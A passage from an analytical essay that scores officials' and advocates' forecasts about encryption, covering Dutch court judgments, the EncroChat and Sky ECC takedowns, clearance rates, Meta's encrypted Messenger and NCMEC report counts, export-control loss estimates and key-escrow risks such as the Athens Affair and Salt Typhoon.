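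Courts could often convict without reading messages. An encrypted phone still has to connect to cell towers. In one case, tower records showed that the phones of an offender and an accomplice had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam, where police stopped both men. Police traced phones this way in 19 percent of the judgments involving dedicated phones, compared with 5 percent of those involving WhatsApp.

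Hartel and van Wegberg take the heavier use of special powers as a sign that encrypted phones put an extra burden on police and taxpayers. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect the types of crime involved. Drug offences made up 53 percent of the judgments involving dedicated phones and only 9 percent of those involving WhatsApp, and detectives investigating drug networks would probably tap and trace more phones even if nobody used encryption. The conviction rates are not adjusted for the type of crime either.

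The WhatsApp group also provides little evidence about messages that police could not read. A judgment may mention WhatsApp because police had obtained the messages from a victim, a customer or an unlocked phone. In one Dutch case, investigators learned of a drug sale after four young people fell ill from drugs they had bought through WhatsApp.

Police had also broken into several of the companies that sold dedicated phones, so some of the convictions rest on messages that the phones were supposed to protect. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the 196 investigations in which police used data from these companies or from the phones themselves, with 83.3 percent in the text and 36.7 percent in the table. On either figure, the study measures how defendants fared when police could sometimes get around the encryption.

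Hartel and van Wegberg oppose building back doors into encryption, and they thank Phil Zimmermann, who created PGP, for conversations that inspired them. These are reasons to check their policy advice carefully, but the court judgments they counted are public, so anyone can repeat the count. They also say they can't draw any conclusion from their data about encryption's effect on investigations.

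### Cases that never reach court

Prosecutors normally bring a case only when they think they have enough evidence to win it. If encryption leaves police without that evidence, the case never reaches a judge and can't lower the conviction rate. The rate could therefore stay the same even if encryption prevented many prosecutions.

| | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
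| Dropped for lack of evidence | 500 | 700 |
| Brought to court | 500 | 300 |
| Convictions | 465 | 279 |
| Conviction rate in court | 93% | 93% |
| Convictions per 100 investigations | 46.5 | 27.9 |

In this example, police lose 200 cases because of encryption, and 186 offenders who would have been convicted go free. The courts still convict 93 percent of defendants, because prosecutors apply the same standard as before to the remaining cases.

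The filter would be imperfect because prosecutors sometimes misjudge cases. If encryption were weakening a large share of cases, some of the weak ones should still reach court and end in acquittal. The Dutch result is therefore modest evidence against widespread damage to cases, but it can't rule out a substantial number of abandoned inquiries. Hartel and van Wegberg asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about cases that police could not bring to court and found that no public statistics existed.

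The same problem affects a review of 78 American sextortion cases, in which offenders use sexual images to blackmail their victims, often for more images. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare, and his colleagues looked for signs that encryption had hampered investigators. In *Sextortion and the Going Dark Debate*, Wittes (2016) reported that it had not been a serious problem in any of the cases. He had argued for taking the FBI's warnings seriously and said the result surprised him, so he probably wasn't looking for a reason to dismiss them.

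All 78 investigations had led to charges, which Wittes immediately acknowledged as a weakness in his evidence. The sample might therefore have missed offenders who confessed nothing and whose computers police could not decrypt.

He also gave reasons to think the result was partly real. Nearly all the cases began when a victim came forward, which gave police the messages from one end of the conversation. Many offenders confessed and seem to have agreed to searches of their computers. Even some who boasted of being master hackers left files unencrypted. These explanations apply much less to terrorism, or to groups that trade images of child abuse, because everyone in those conversations wants to keep them secret.

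Wittes expected encryption to cause trouble later, as phones and messaging services encrypted more by default. Sextortionists often have dozens of victims, and police usually find the others through the offender's own devices and accounts. If an offender kept quiet and police could not read his files, prosecutors might convict him for one victim and never find the rest, and the case would still count as a success in court statistics.

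Wittes described two signs that this was happening. Investigators would state in affidavits that they believed there were more victims but could not identify them because the chat logs were encrypted, or they would report having traced the victims laboriously through metadata. Unlike Freeh and Comey, he said what evidence would bear out his forecast, though he set no date or threshold. His review covers cases from before WhatsApp's switch had its full effect, so it would be worth repeating with recent ones.

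### The criminal phone networks

Buyers of dedicated encrypted phones provide the best test of Freeh's warning that criminals would use the phone "with impunity", because they paid high prices for strong encryption and the sellers did not offer police a key.

Many criminals who used encrypted phones are now in prison or awaiting trial. French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, a phone network that organised crime groups used widely, and read and shared more than 115 million messages and photographs, according to Computer Weekly's *Three years on, EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6,500 arrests*. By June 2023, the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide and the seizure of nearly €900 million. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) counts 197 "High Value Targets" among those arrested. The European agencies have not announced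 a more recent overall total of EncroChat arrests.

Police took down Sky ECC, another encrypted service, in 2021. That March, Belgian police arrested dozens of people and seized more than 17 tonnes of cocaine, according to Arab News' *Europol*. The FBI and its partners created a third service, Anom, so criminals who used it were sending their messages to investigators.

Investigators are still working through the messages. Raids in Europe and Turkey on 15 April 2025 drew on messages from Sky ECC and Anom and led to 232 arrests, according to *Encrypted App Intelligence Exposes Sprawling Criminal Networks Across Europe* in Albanian Daily News. In June 2026 police in Kosovo arrested five suspected members of a drug network after an investigation that used Sky ECC messages, according to *Encrypted messages expose Kosovo crime network behind €80m drug empire* in The Brussels Times.

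Defendants have challenged EncroChat evidence in several countries. According to The Record, British police had made more than 2,800 arrests from EncroChat messages by 2022, and in May 2023 the National Crime Agency won a case that had threatened to undermine those arrests. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prosecutors could obtain EncroChat data that another member state already held. It added that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict and the defendant has no effective way to comment on it. The arrest totals don't show how many of the people arrested were convicted.

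Even so, thousands of arrests refute the literal claim that criminals with strong encryption would communicate with impunity. Freeh does not seem to have considered that criminals might gather on a few specialist networks, where police could investigate all of them at once.

The operations also give the warnings some support. Users of these networks had exchanged millions of messages about crimes, and it took exceptional international operations to read them. Until then, many users presumably had near impunity. The number of arrests that followed roughly indicates how much crime the encryption had been hiding.

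Police may find it hard to repeat this success against ordinary apps. They could take over EncroChat and Sky ECC because they had good reason to suspect that the companies served criminals, whereas most users of WhatsApp and Signal are innocent. Only nine of the Dutch judgments mentioned Signal and only two mentioned Telegram, so the study provides almost no evidence about criminals who move to popular apps. If criminals stop buying special phones because of the arrests, the same method will catch fewer of them.

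### Crime and clearance rates since 2014

A clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that police consider solved, usually because they have charged a suspect. Unlike conviction rates, clearance rates include inquiries that never reach court, so they avoid the selection problem in the Dutch study. If default encryption had severely hampered investigations, clearance rates should have dropped after 2014 and stayed low.

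Police in the United States cleared about 64 percent of murders in 2014 and about 61 percent in 2024, according to the FBI's annual figures. The testable version of Freeh's 1997 forecast requires a fall of at least ten percentage points within ten years, but the fall was only about three points at the ten-year date. If we read "will" as a 95 percent probability, the forecast scores 0.90.

But the clearance rate did not fall smoothly. In 2022 it was about 52 percent, roughly twelve points below its 2014 level. If "within ten years" means at any time in the decade, the forecast was correct and scores 0.0025, so the result depends on how the phrase is read.

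Encryption probably does not explain the low point in 2022. Murders had risen by nearly 30 percent in 2020, which left detectives with many more cases, and the pandemic disrupted police work. The clearance rate then recovered by about nine percentage points in two years, while phones and messages remained at least as well encrypted as before. The figures around 2021 are also less certain, because the FBI changed its reporting system and many police forces failed to submit data.

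American crime rates support the officials' warnings no better. Litt had expected the threat to public safety to grow in proportion to the spread of encryption. Default encryption spread to nearly every new phone between 2014 and 2024, but police recorded almost the same rate of violent crime in both years. The murder rate rose from about 4.5 per 100,000 people in 2014 to more than 6 in 2020 and 2021, then fell to about 5 in 2024. Preliminary figures from large cities show another steep fall in 2025.

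England and Wales had a little over 500 homicides in the year to March 2015 and a similar number in the year to March 2025, with around 700 in some of the years between. The population grew over the decade, so the homicide rate fell slightly. As in the United States, there is no sign of a lasting rise in homicides after encryption spread.

In England and Wales, however, the share of recorded offences for which police charged or summonsed a suspect fell from about 16 percent in the year to March 2015 to less than 6 percent in the year to March 2022, and it has recovered only slightly since. An official who had predicted in 2014 that default encryption would cut the charge rate by more than half would now appear to have been right.

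Encryption probably explains little of the fall in charge rates. Police forces in England and Wales lost about 20,000 officers between 2010 and 2018. They also began to record many offences they had previously missed, which lowers the charge rate even if the number of charges stays the same. Charge rates also fell for theft and criminal damage, where few cases depend on encrypted messages. Encryption may have contributed to the fall in some kinds of case, but the national figures do not separate its effect from those of other causes.

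A steady clearance rate can refute a forecast of collapse. If encryption had devastated American murder investigations, the clearance rate would have shown a lasting fall unless some other change had improved them by almost as much. New evidence from phones probably offset part of any loss, since a suspect's phone now leaves location records and cloud data that did not exist in the 1990s, but it is much harder to believe that this evidence offset a collapse.

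A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. There were about 17,000 murders in the United States in 2024. If encryption had prevented police from solving one in fifty, about 340 more would have gone unsolved, lowering the clearance rate by two percentage points. The rate fell by about three points in 2015 and another two in 2016, then rose by about two in 2017. An analyst looking only at the national totals could not distinguish an effect of that size from this ordinary variation.

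## Meta's switch to encrypted messaging as a test of police forecasts

Meta made encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. The switch allows a narrower test than national crime figures do. British police and Meta staff had both estimated how far reports of suspected child abuse would fall, and an outside organisation counted those reports before and after the change.

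Meta's switch tests forecasts about an earlier stage of police work than the wiretap counts cover. Police who request a wiretap already have a suspect, but when a company can't see abuse on its own service, police may never learn that there is anyone to investigate.

### How a report reaches the police

American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that Congress has designated as the national clearing house. NCMEC has run its reporting system, the CyberTipline, since 1998.

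Many companies look anyway, using software that turns each uploaded picture or video into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies have chosen to use its shared list of more than 12.1 million hashes. Meta's servers can't check end-to-end encrypted chats against the list, but the company can still review a message if someone in the chat reports it.

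NCMEC tries to work out where each incident happened and passes the report to police there. In 2025, 77 percent of reports concerned users outside the United States. British reports go to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the country's work against serious and organised crime. Its referrals bureau receives about 1,700 a week, according to the NCA's February 2026 statement *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*.

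Some reports are much more useful than others. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, and "informational" if it contains too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. Even referrals vary in usefulness. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives from Platforms, NCMEC, and Law Enforcement on the CyberTipline*, found that two reports about people who each uploaded one image can look almost the same, yet only one may lead police to a child whom the uploader is still abusing.

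### The numbers on record

Meta's staff first estimated the effect of encryption in February 2019, shortly before Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan. They calculated that if Meta had already encrypted Messenger, it would have sent NCMEC 6.4 million reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation in 2018 instead of 18.4 million, a drop of 65 percent. Paul and Horwitz (2026) described the estimate in the Reuters article *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*, using internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta.

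A later version of the same briefing gave the number of cases in which Meta would have been unable to volunteer data to police: 600 of child exploitation, 1,454 of sextortion, 152 of terrorism and 9 of threatened school shootings. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, wrote to a colleague that March, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." Antigone Davis, the head of safety, expected encrypted Messenger to be far worse than WhatsApp, because Facebook helps adults find children they don't know and then move to a private chat with them.

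In 2023 Meta employees warned that 7.5 million reports a year could disappear, according to IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse* (2026). That article credits CNBC with first reporting the documents. The Reuters article does not include this figure, so the evidence for it is less direct than for the 2019 estimate.

In April 2024, four months after the switch had begun, the National Crime Agency estimated in *European police chiefs call for end-to-end encryption roll out to include public* that British police would lose 92 percent of the reports they received from Facebook each year and 85 percent of those from Instagram. It added that such reports had contributed each month to about 800 arrests and the protection of about 1,200 children.

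The agency said that reports "will" be lost, but it only implied that arrests would fall. It put the figures side by side, and many readers would have concluded that most of the 800 arrests were at risk. Because it did not say how many of those arrests depended on Meta's reports, or predict how many would stop, the warning about arrests is harder to score.

### How far the reports fell

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop occurred because Meta, and no other company, began grouping reports about the same viral image or video in March 2024. NCMEC's chief legal officer told a House subcommittee that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, about 7 million fewer than the year before (Souras 2025, *Testimony of Yiota Souras*). Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after NCMEC adjusted for the grouping.

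Meta's public response has focused on the grouping. In a Telegraph article that the NZ Herald also carried, a Facebook spokesman said that grouping "contributed significantly to the drop", and Meta (2026) repeated the point in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Grouping does account for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million reports missing from the raw count, but the other 7 million are still missing after NCMEC has undone the grouping.

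Facebook sent 17,838,422 reports in 2023, according to NCMEC's *2023 Reports by ESP* (2024), and about 39 percent fewer the next year. The total from all other companies barely changed, going from about 18.4 million to 18.3 million. If abuse or reporting had declined across the internet, that total should have fallen too. This is the best evidence that encryption caused much of Facebook's drop.

The steady total hides large changes at individual companies. Souras testified that Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each sent at least 20 percent fewer reports in 2024, and she called these falls inexplicable. If whatever caused those falls would also have cut Facebook's reports by 20 percent, encryption explains only about 3.3 million of its missing reports. Alex Murray, the NCA's director of threat leadership, argued that Facebook's decline contrasted with increases at other leading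 social media firms. Some firms must have sent more reports to keep the total steady, but the article that quoted him also listed four that had not.

In May 2024 the REPORT Act added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to the crimes that companies must report, which raised the number of reports. Enticement reports rose from 186,000 in 2023 to 546,000 in 2024, an increase too small to mask much of a 6.9 million fall. They reached 1.4 million in 2025, which makes later totals harder to compare with those from before the switch.

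The fall in reports could also reflect less abuse, but a 39 percent drop in abuse within a year, at the one company that had just encrypted its chats, would be a remarkable coincidence. Meta told Reuters that it had spent the years before the launch building safety features, including accounts that stop unknown adults from starting conversations with minors, and these would also reduce reports if they worked. However, police recorded 51,672 online child sexual abuse crimes in 2024, up 26 percent, according to Coast FM's *Worst social media app for child abuse offences revealed* (2025).

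A change in EU privacy law in December 2020 had already removed the legal basis for companies to scan messages voluntarily. NCMEC's reports for EU countries fell by about 58 percent until lawmakers restored that basis, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The drop didn't involve encryption, which supports the simpler explanation that reports fall when companies can't or don't scan messages.

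The pattern is less consistent across countries. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* compares referrals about abuse material in the two halves of 2024. In the second half, they fell by about 24 percent worldwide, which fits a switch that finished in the summer, and by 54 percent in the Philippines, where Messenger is very popular. But they rose in 88 of the 199 jurisdictions with enough referrals to compare, including Ukraine, where they rose by 72 percent, so encryption was not the only thing changing.

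NCMEC has a stake in the explanation. Its policy statement, *Briefly*, opposes end-to-end encryption without some way of detecting child exploitation, and cites the fall at Facebook in support. But Meta has helped to fund NCMEC's Take It Down service and the system that sends its reports to police, so NCMEC also had some reason not to blame the company. NCMEC volunteered the other causes itself, and the 2023 counts were public before anyone needed them for this argument.

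### Scoring the access claim

| Forecast | Predicted loss | Closest published outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta staff, 2019 | 65% of all Meta's reports | Facebook down 39% in 2024 | Right direction, probably too high |
| Meta staff, 2023 | 7.5 million reports a year | Facebook down 6.9 million in 2024 | Close |
| NCA, 2024, Facebook | 92% of reports to British police | Facebook down 39% worldwide in 2024 | Probably too high, but no matching British figure |
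| NCA, 2024, Instagram | 85% of reports to British police | Meta never made encryption the default | Condition not met |
| NCA, 2024, cases (implied) | Fewer than 800 arrests and 1,200 protected children a month | About 1,000 arrests and 1,200 children | No fall visible |

The access claim tested here is that police will lose reports because companies can no longer see the abuse. If the claim is read as a forecast that Facebook's reports would fall by at least a quarter in the first year, it came true, and it scores 0.0025 if "will" means a 95 percent probability. If the threshold is instead the NCA's 92 percent and the outcome is measured with the worldwide figures, the forecast failed and scores 0.90.

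The first-year figure understates the full effect because Meta was still encrypting chats for about half of 2024. If coverage rose steadily from zero at the start of January to 100 percent at the end of July, it would have averaged about 71 percent over the year. A 39 percent fall would then imply a loss of about 55 percent in a year of full coverage, which is close to the 58 percent that NCMEC saw in the EU and well below 92 percent.

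These numbers are hard to reconcile with a 92 percent loss. That loss would produce a 39 percent fall only if average encryption coverage in 2024 was 42 percent, equivalent to Meta encrypting nothing before August and everything from then on. Encryption may have hidden growth in reports, which would close some of the gap. If Facebook's reports would otherwise have risen by a fifth, the full-year estimate rises to about 69 percent.

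The NCA could still be right about Britain. Its forecast covered reports that reached British police, while the worldwide count includes viral images that police mostly ignore. If the useful British reports came largely from private messages and the rest came from public posts, encryption would remove a much larger share of the useful reports than of the total. Facebook's British figures from before and after the switch would settle the question, but the agency's statements give only totals for all companies.

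The forecast can't be scored for Instagram. Meta had planned to encrypt direct messages there too, so the NCA had good reason to include them. But encryption on Instagram stayed optional and few people used it, according to Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove the option, and in August a New Mexico judge ordered the company to keep it off for five years. The protocol for scoring warnings excludes forecasts whose conditions were never met. A stricter scorer might count this one as a miss, because the NCA wrote that the reports "will be lost" without making that conditional on Meta going ahead.

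Meta increased its scanning on Instagram, and acknowledged in its letter to Grassley that this caused a temporary surge in duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025. A combined total of Facebook and Instagram reports for that year would therefore understate how many reports encryption removed from Messenger.

Quarterly figures are no better as a measure. By Meta's count, Facebook and Instagram together sent over 3.7 million reports in the second quarter of 2023 and over 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, about 30 percent fewer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one reflects the grouping of reports and includes the new categories of crime. The earlier quarter was also unusually low, since Facebook alone must have averaged at least 4.7 million reports in the other three quarters of 2023 to reach its annual total.

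The April 2024 statement also gave figures on the use of data supplied in response to warrants, which is closer to the older warnings' claim about access. The National Crime Agency said that one stream of this data from technology companies had led to 327 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tonnes of Class A drugs in three months. It warned that encryption would hamper such work but did not estimate by how much, so the warning cannot be scored.

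### Arrests and protected children

The claim about cases does worse. In May 2026 the National Crime Agency reported that police across the UK were arresting 1,000 offenders and protecting about 1,200 children each month. Arrests had risen by a quarter since the forecast, and the number of protected children had not changed. If the claim is restated as a forecast that monthly arrests would be at least 10 percent lower two years later, it scores 0.90. The scorer chose the 10 percent threshold, but any threshold that required a fall would give the same result.

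British police also have more reports than before. Referrals to the NCA from online platforms reached almost 100,000 in 2025, four times as many as six years earlier. If they had grown at a constant rate, there would have been about 63,000 in 2023 and 79,000 in 2024, but the real numbers could have dipped in 2024 and recovered.

An older series shows how misleading the interpolation could be. According to WiredGov, industry reports concerning the UK more than tripled in a year, from 97,727 in 2021 to 316,900 in 2022, well before Meta changed Messenger. That series counts everything American companies detected, so it can't fill the gap in the NCA's referrals, but a measure that varies this much for other reasons is poorly suited to detecting the effect of one company's decision.

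Total referrals could have reached a record even if Facebook's fell severely. If Facebook supplied a third of 63,000 referrals in 2023 and then lost 92 percent of them, the other companies' referrals would have had to rise from 42,000 to about 98,000 by 2025 to produce the record total. That is a steep increase, but the REPORT Act and the extra scanning on Instagram both pushed referrals up.

The reports in the total also vary widely in quality. The Record reported that Meta sent NCMEC nearly 11 million reports in 2025, many with alleged problems of "consistency and quality". At the New Mexico trial, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", and a Meta policy executive blamed federal reporting law for the volume (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Errors in routing reports can distort the numbers too. Meta says that in January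 2026 it discovered a coding error at NCMEC, and that fixing it cut one class of reports to American police task forces by about 45 percent.

The number of reports a platform sends is only loosely related to the number of crimes police record on it, as Snapchat shows. Its owner, Snap, sent 1,174,698 reports in 2024, according to NCMEC, about a tenth of the 10.9 million incidents that Facebook still reported. Yet police recorded 11,912 online child abuse crimes on Snapchat that year. WhatsApp came second with 1,870 and Instagram third with 1,705, so Facebook had fewer than 1,705. The WhatsApp figure also shows that police find some crimes on an encrypted app, presumably through victims, seized phones and users' own reports.

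Police capacity probably affects the arrest figures more than the supply of reports does. The NCA receives about 1,700 reports a week, or 7,400 a month, which is roughly seven for every arrest. If officers already have more leads than they can follow, they could lose thousands and still make as many arrests. The monthly totals would then not show the harm to children whom the missing reports would have identified. More officers or better tools could also have raised arrests while encryption was holding them down.

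Police protected about 1.5 children for every arrest in the 2024 figures and 1.2 in the 2026 figures, which is consistent with that kind of harm. Encryption would produce this drop if private messages had been the best source for identifying victims. A shift towards arresting people who collect images but have no contact with children would also produce it. The drop is weak evidence for this reason and because all four numbers behind it are rounded.

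The NCA wants to show that encryption is damaging investigations, but it also wants credit for making more arrests than ever. Its February 2026 statement attributes the flow of British referrals to an "increase" in reports to NCMEC and cites the total of more than 20 million for 2024, although that was far below the 2023 total. In May 2025 Murray said that encryption was hindering the agency's ability to investigate and arrest offenders, without estimating how many arrests it had prevented. If the agency believed that most of 800 monthly arrests were in danger, it had good reason to count the ones it lost.

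### The company's staff and the agency

Meta's employees were more accurate than the NCA, as far as the published figures allow a comparison. Their 2023 estimate of 7.5 million missing reports is about 42 percent of what Facebook had sent that year. The NCA expected to lose 92 percent of Facebook's reports in Britain. Both could be right only if British reports depended on private messages far more than reports elsewhere did.

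The 7.5 million figure may be too low. If the 2024 fall represents 71 percent of the full effect, encryption removes about 9.7 million reports a year. The 2019 estimate was too high, because it predicted a 65 percent loss across all of Meta's apps, and a 55 percent loss at Facebook would be a smaller share of the company's total. But it described Meta's reporting in 2018, and the staff who made it could not have known how much Instagram or the company's scanning would grow over the next five years.

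Better information explains a good deal of the difference. Meta's staff could look up how many reports had come from Messenger, while the NCA saw only the reports that reached Britain. The staff also had less to gain from exaggerating, because they were writing in private and their warnings went against a plan their chief executive was about to announce. Safety teams benefit when a company takes safety risks seriously, but their employer would have much preferred a lower estimate.

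The documents call for some caution because New Mexico's attorney general, who selected them, was trying to prove that Meta had misled the public. He had a strong incentive to file the most alarming estimates and leave out any reassuring ones, such as a prediction that only 2 million reports would be lost. The 7.5 million figure is still impressive, because he could have chosen it for its accuracy only if NCMEC's later count had come out near it.

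The staff's warnings that relied less on numbers have a mixed record. Bickert's warning that encryption would leave Meta with "no way to find" planned terrorist attacks or the exploitation of children was too strong, since Meta's apps still send millions of reports, some of them from encrypted chats that users flagged. Davis's forecast that Messenger would be far worse than WhatsApp can't be checked against report counts, because encryption hides the abuse she was worried about.

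Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company built its new safety features before the launch because of Bickert and Davis's concerns. If so, their warnings may have prevented some of the abuse they feared, although the reports still disappeared roughly as the staff had predicted. In March 2026 the jury in New Mexico decided that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were, and ordered the company to pay $375 million.

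## How the forecasts of encryption's defenders fared

The companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups that opposed the FBI also made forecasts, and had sales, reputations and donations at stake. Companies predicted that export controls would cost them billions of dollars. Cryptographers predicted that attackers would exploit any access built for police. Others argued that police would gain so much new data that they could manage without reading encrypted messages.

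### Sales and jobs lost to export controls

American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption until 2000, and from 1993 they told Congress how much the requirement would cost them. The main estimates appear in the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), in testimony by the browser company Netscape (1996), and in *Doomed to Repeat History* by Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015).

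| Date | Who made or sponsored the forecast | Predicted loss | Controls in force throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group | $6–9 billion of revenue "at risk" | No period given |
| December 1995 | Computer Systems Policy Project, sponsored by 13 technology companies | In 2000, $3–6 billion on encryption products and $30–60 billion on related computer systems | No |
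| September 1996 | Netscape | Tens of millions of dollars of its own sales that year | Yes |
| April 1998 | Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank | $35–95 billion over five years | For about two of the five years |

A San Francisco Examiner brief, which DRG (1996) reposted in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, made the 1995 forecast more alarming. Its headline presented the top of the range forecast for 2000 as a present cost. In 1996, Senator Patrick Leahy, who wanted looser controls, cited the same project's forecast that more than 200,000 jobs would be lost by 2000. BSA told a House committee that software companies employed more than 500,000 people and that export controls "directly threaten to end this story" of American success, but it did not say how many jobs would be lost, or when.

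Nobody could reliably count lost sales. A foreign customer might reject an American bid because of weak encryption, price or service, and often didn't tell the losing bidder the reason. When the rules blocked a whole office program because it contained encryption, an analyst could count either the value of the encryption or the price of the program. That choice accounts for the tenfold gap between the two ranges in the 1995 forecast. The National Research Council could not establish the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It also noted a survey that found $160 million of known losses in 1993, a year in which BSA estimated that at least $6 billion was at risk.

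Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the harm to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economy loses only the gains from trade, which are usually a fraction of the sales. Estimates of that loss for all American export controls, including those on weapons and machinery, ranged from $500 million to $14 billion.

According to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998), the Economic Strategy Institute's main author called its study the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. The study included indirect losses, such as the savings that companies would miss if security worries kept them off cheaper networks. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item forwarded by McCullagh (1998), gives upper figures of $96 billion without key escrow and $140 billion with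 it. The difference implies almost $9 billion a year for escrow alone, far above the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $200 million to $2 billion a year. Microsoft's *HighTech CEOs Release Studies on ECommerce and Encryption at BSA Forum* says that BSA's own study also put the cost to consumers at billions of dollars a year. Congress never required escrow, so none of these figures can be checked against outcomes.

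The loss forecasts are hard to score for a similar reason. Most of them assumed that the controls would stay, but the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, before the largest predicted losses were due. The protocol for scoring warnings therefore sets those forecasts aside. The companies got the remedy they wanted, unlike officials, who were mostly refused theirs, and the forecasts may have helped to end the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes growing pressure on Congress from industry and privacy groups, and inflated estimates would have helped that campaign as much as accurate ones.

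Two forecasts covered only years when the controls were in force. Netscape's was for 1996. The other was for 1999, when the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that encryption policy would cost consumers $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion, as quoted in FreedomWorks' advocacy paper *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*. Both forecasts included dates and amounts, unlike Freeh's, but there seems to be no count of the actual losses.

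Licensing records offer a partial check on lost sales. In fiscal 1999 the government approved 1,517 applications to export encryption, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20, worth about $13 million. The denied sales were worth far less than the predicted loss of $7 billion to $19 billion a year. But they leave out sales that companies never pursued because they expected a refusal, and the National Research Council heard that some foreign customers did not approach American suppliers at all. Amy Hess of the FBI made the same objection to the wiretap counts. The objection is equally fair in both cases, and it suited the companies as much as it suited the bureau.

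The industry also predicted that American companies would "no longer dominate this field" unless the rules changed, as the House Judiciary Committee recorded in its 1997 report on the export bill that Litt opposed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was still expanding, although an industry coalition had paid for part of the research. Growth in the number of foreign products does not show that they took many sales, and the rules changed before anyone could see whether American dominance would end.

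Kehl and colleagues, who worked for a think tank that favoured strong encryption, argue that the growth of online banking and commerce after 2000 proved encryption's defenders right. That growth supports the general claim that online business needed encryption, but not the estimates of lost sales, because it happened after the controls had ended.

### Whether attackers use access built for police

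In 1997 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, convened eleven cryptographers and security specialists to examine key escrow. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) concluded that meeting police requirements "will result in substantial sacrifices in security". All eleven returned to the subject with four new co-authors in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), which forecast that guaranteed access would create concentrated targets that "could attract bad actors".

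They reason that because police want data quickly and at any hour, somebody must keep the keys within easy reach. The keyholder then can't take the usual precautions for such valuable secrets, such as storing them offline or splitting them among several people. A thief or corrupt employee who obtains the keys can read whatever police could read. Guaranteed access also conflicts with forward secrecy, a design that deletes each temporary key after use so that someone who steals a server's key today can't decrypt last year's messages.

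The cryptographers also had a stake in the debate. Ronald Rivest had co-founded a company that sold encryption, Josh Benaloh worked for Microsoft, and a public defeat would have hurt all their reputations. Like the officials' forecasts, theirs gave no dates or rates, and in 2015 they used the word "could", which makes them as hard to score as Comey's warnings. The United States never required access to encrypted products, so the forecasts can be tested only indirectly, mostly on the systems that phone companies built for tapping ordinary calls.

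In 1994 Matt Blaze found a way to use the Clipper chip's strong encryption while shutting the police out. His method gave attackers no way in, so it is weak evidence that escrow exposes users to attack. It does support the cryptographers' separate claim that escrow is hard to design correctly, because the NSA designed this system and missed the flaw.

From August 2004 until early March 2005, intruders used software built for lawful police wiretaps to listen to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the attack. The wiretap software was part of Vodafone's telephone exchanges, which Ericsson had made. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, which would have kept a record of them. The intruders planted hidden software that switched on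 the wiretap functions and copied calls to prepaid phones. Investigators never publicly established how the intruders first got into the exchanges, and an insider may have helped. The wiretap software gave the intruders a ready-made tool once they were inside, but it was probably not how they got in.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that the hackers might have reached systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about law enforcement requests. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

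The public evidence does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. An August 2025 advisory from American and allied agencies describes them entering through known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Once inside, they found information about police surveillance worth stealing, since a foreign spy service would like to know which of its agents the FBI is watching. Abelson and colleagues gave a similar example in 2015, in which Chinese hackers read Google's database of surveillance targets. But the hackers would probably still have stolen the phone companies' call records if there had been no wiretap systems.

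In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The advice shows that the agency considered encryption a good defence against the attack that prompted it. Defenders of encryption took this as the government conceding their argument, but CISA protects networks and does not investigate crimes, so it had little to lose by recommending encryption. That same month an FBI official recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that still lets a company comply with a warrant.

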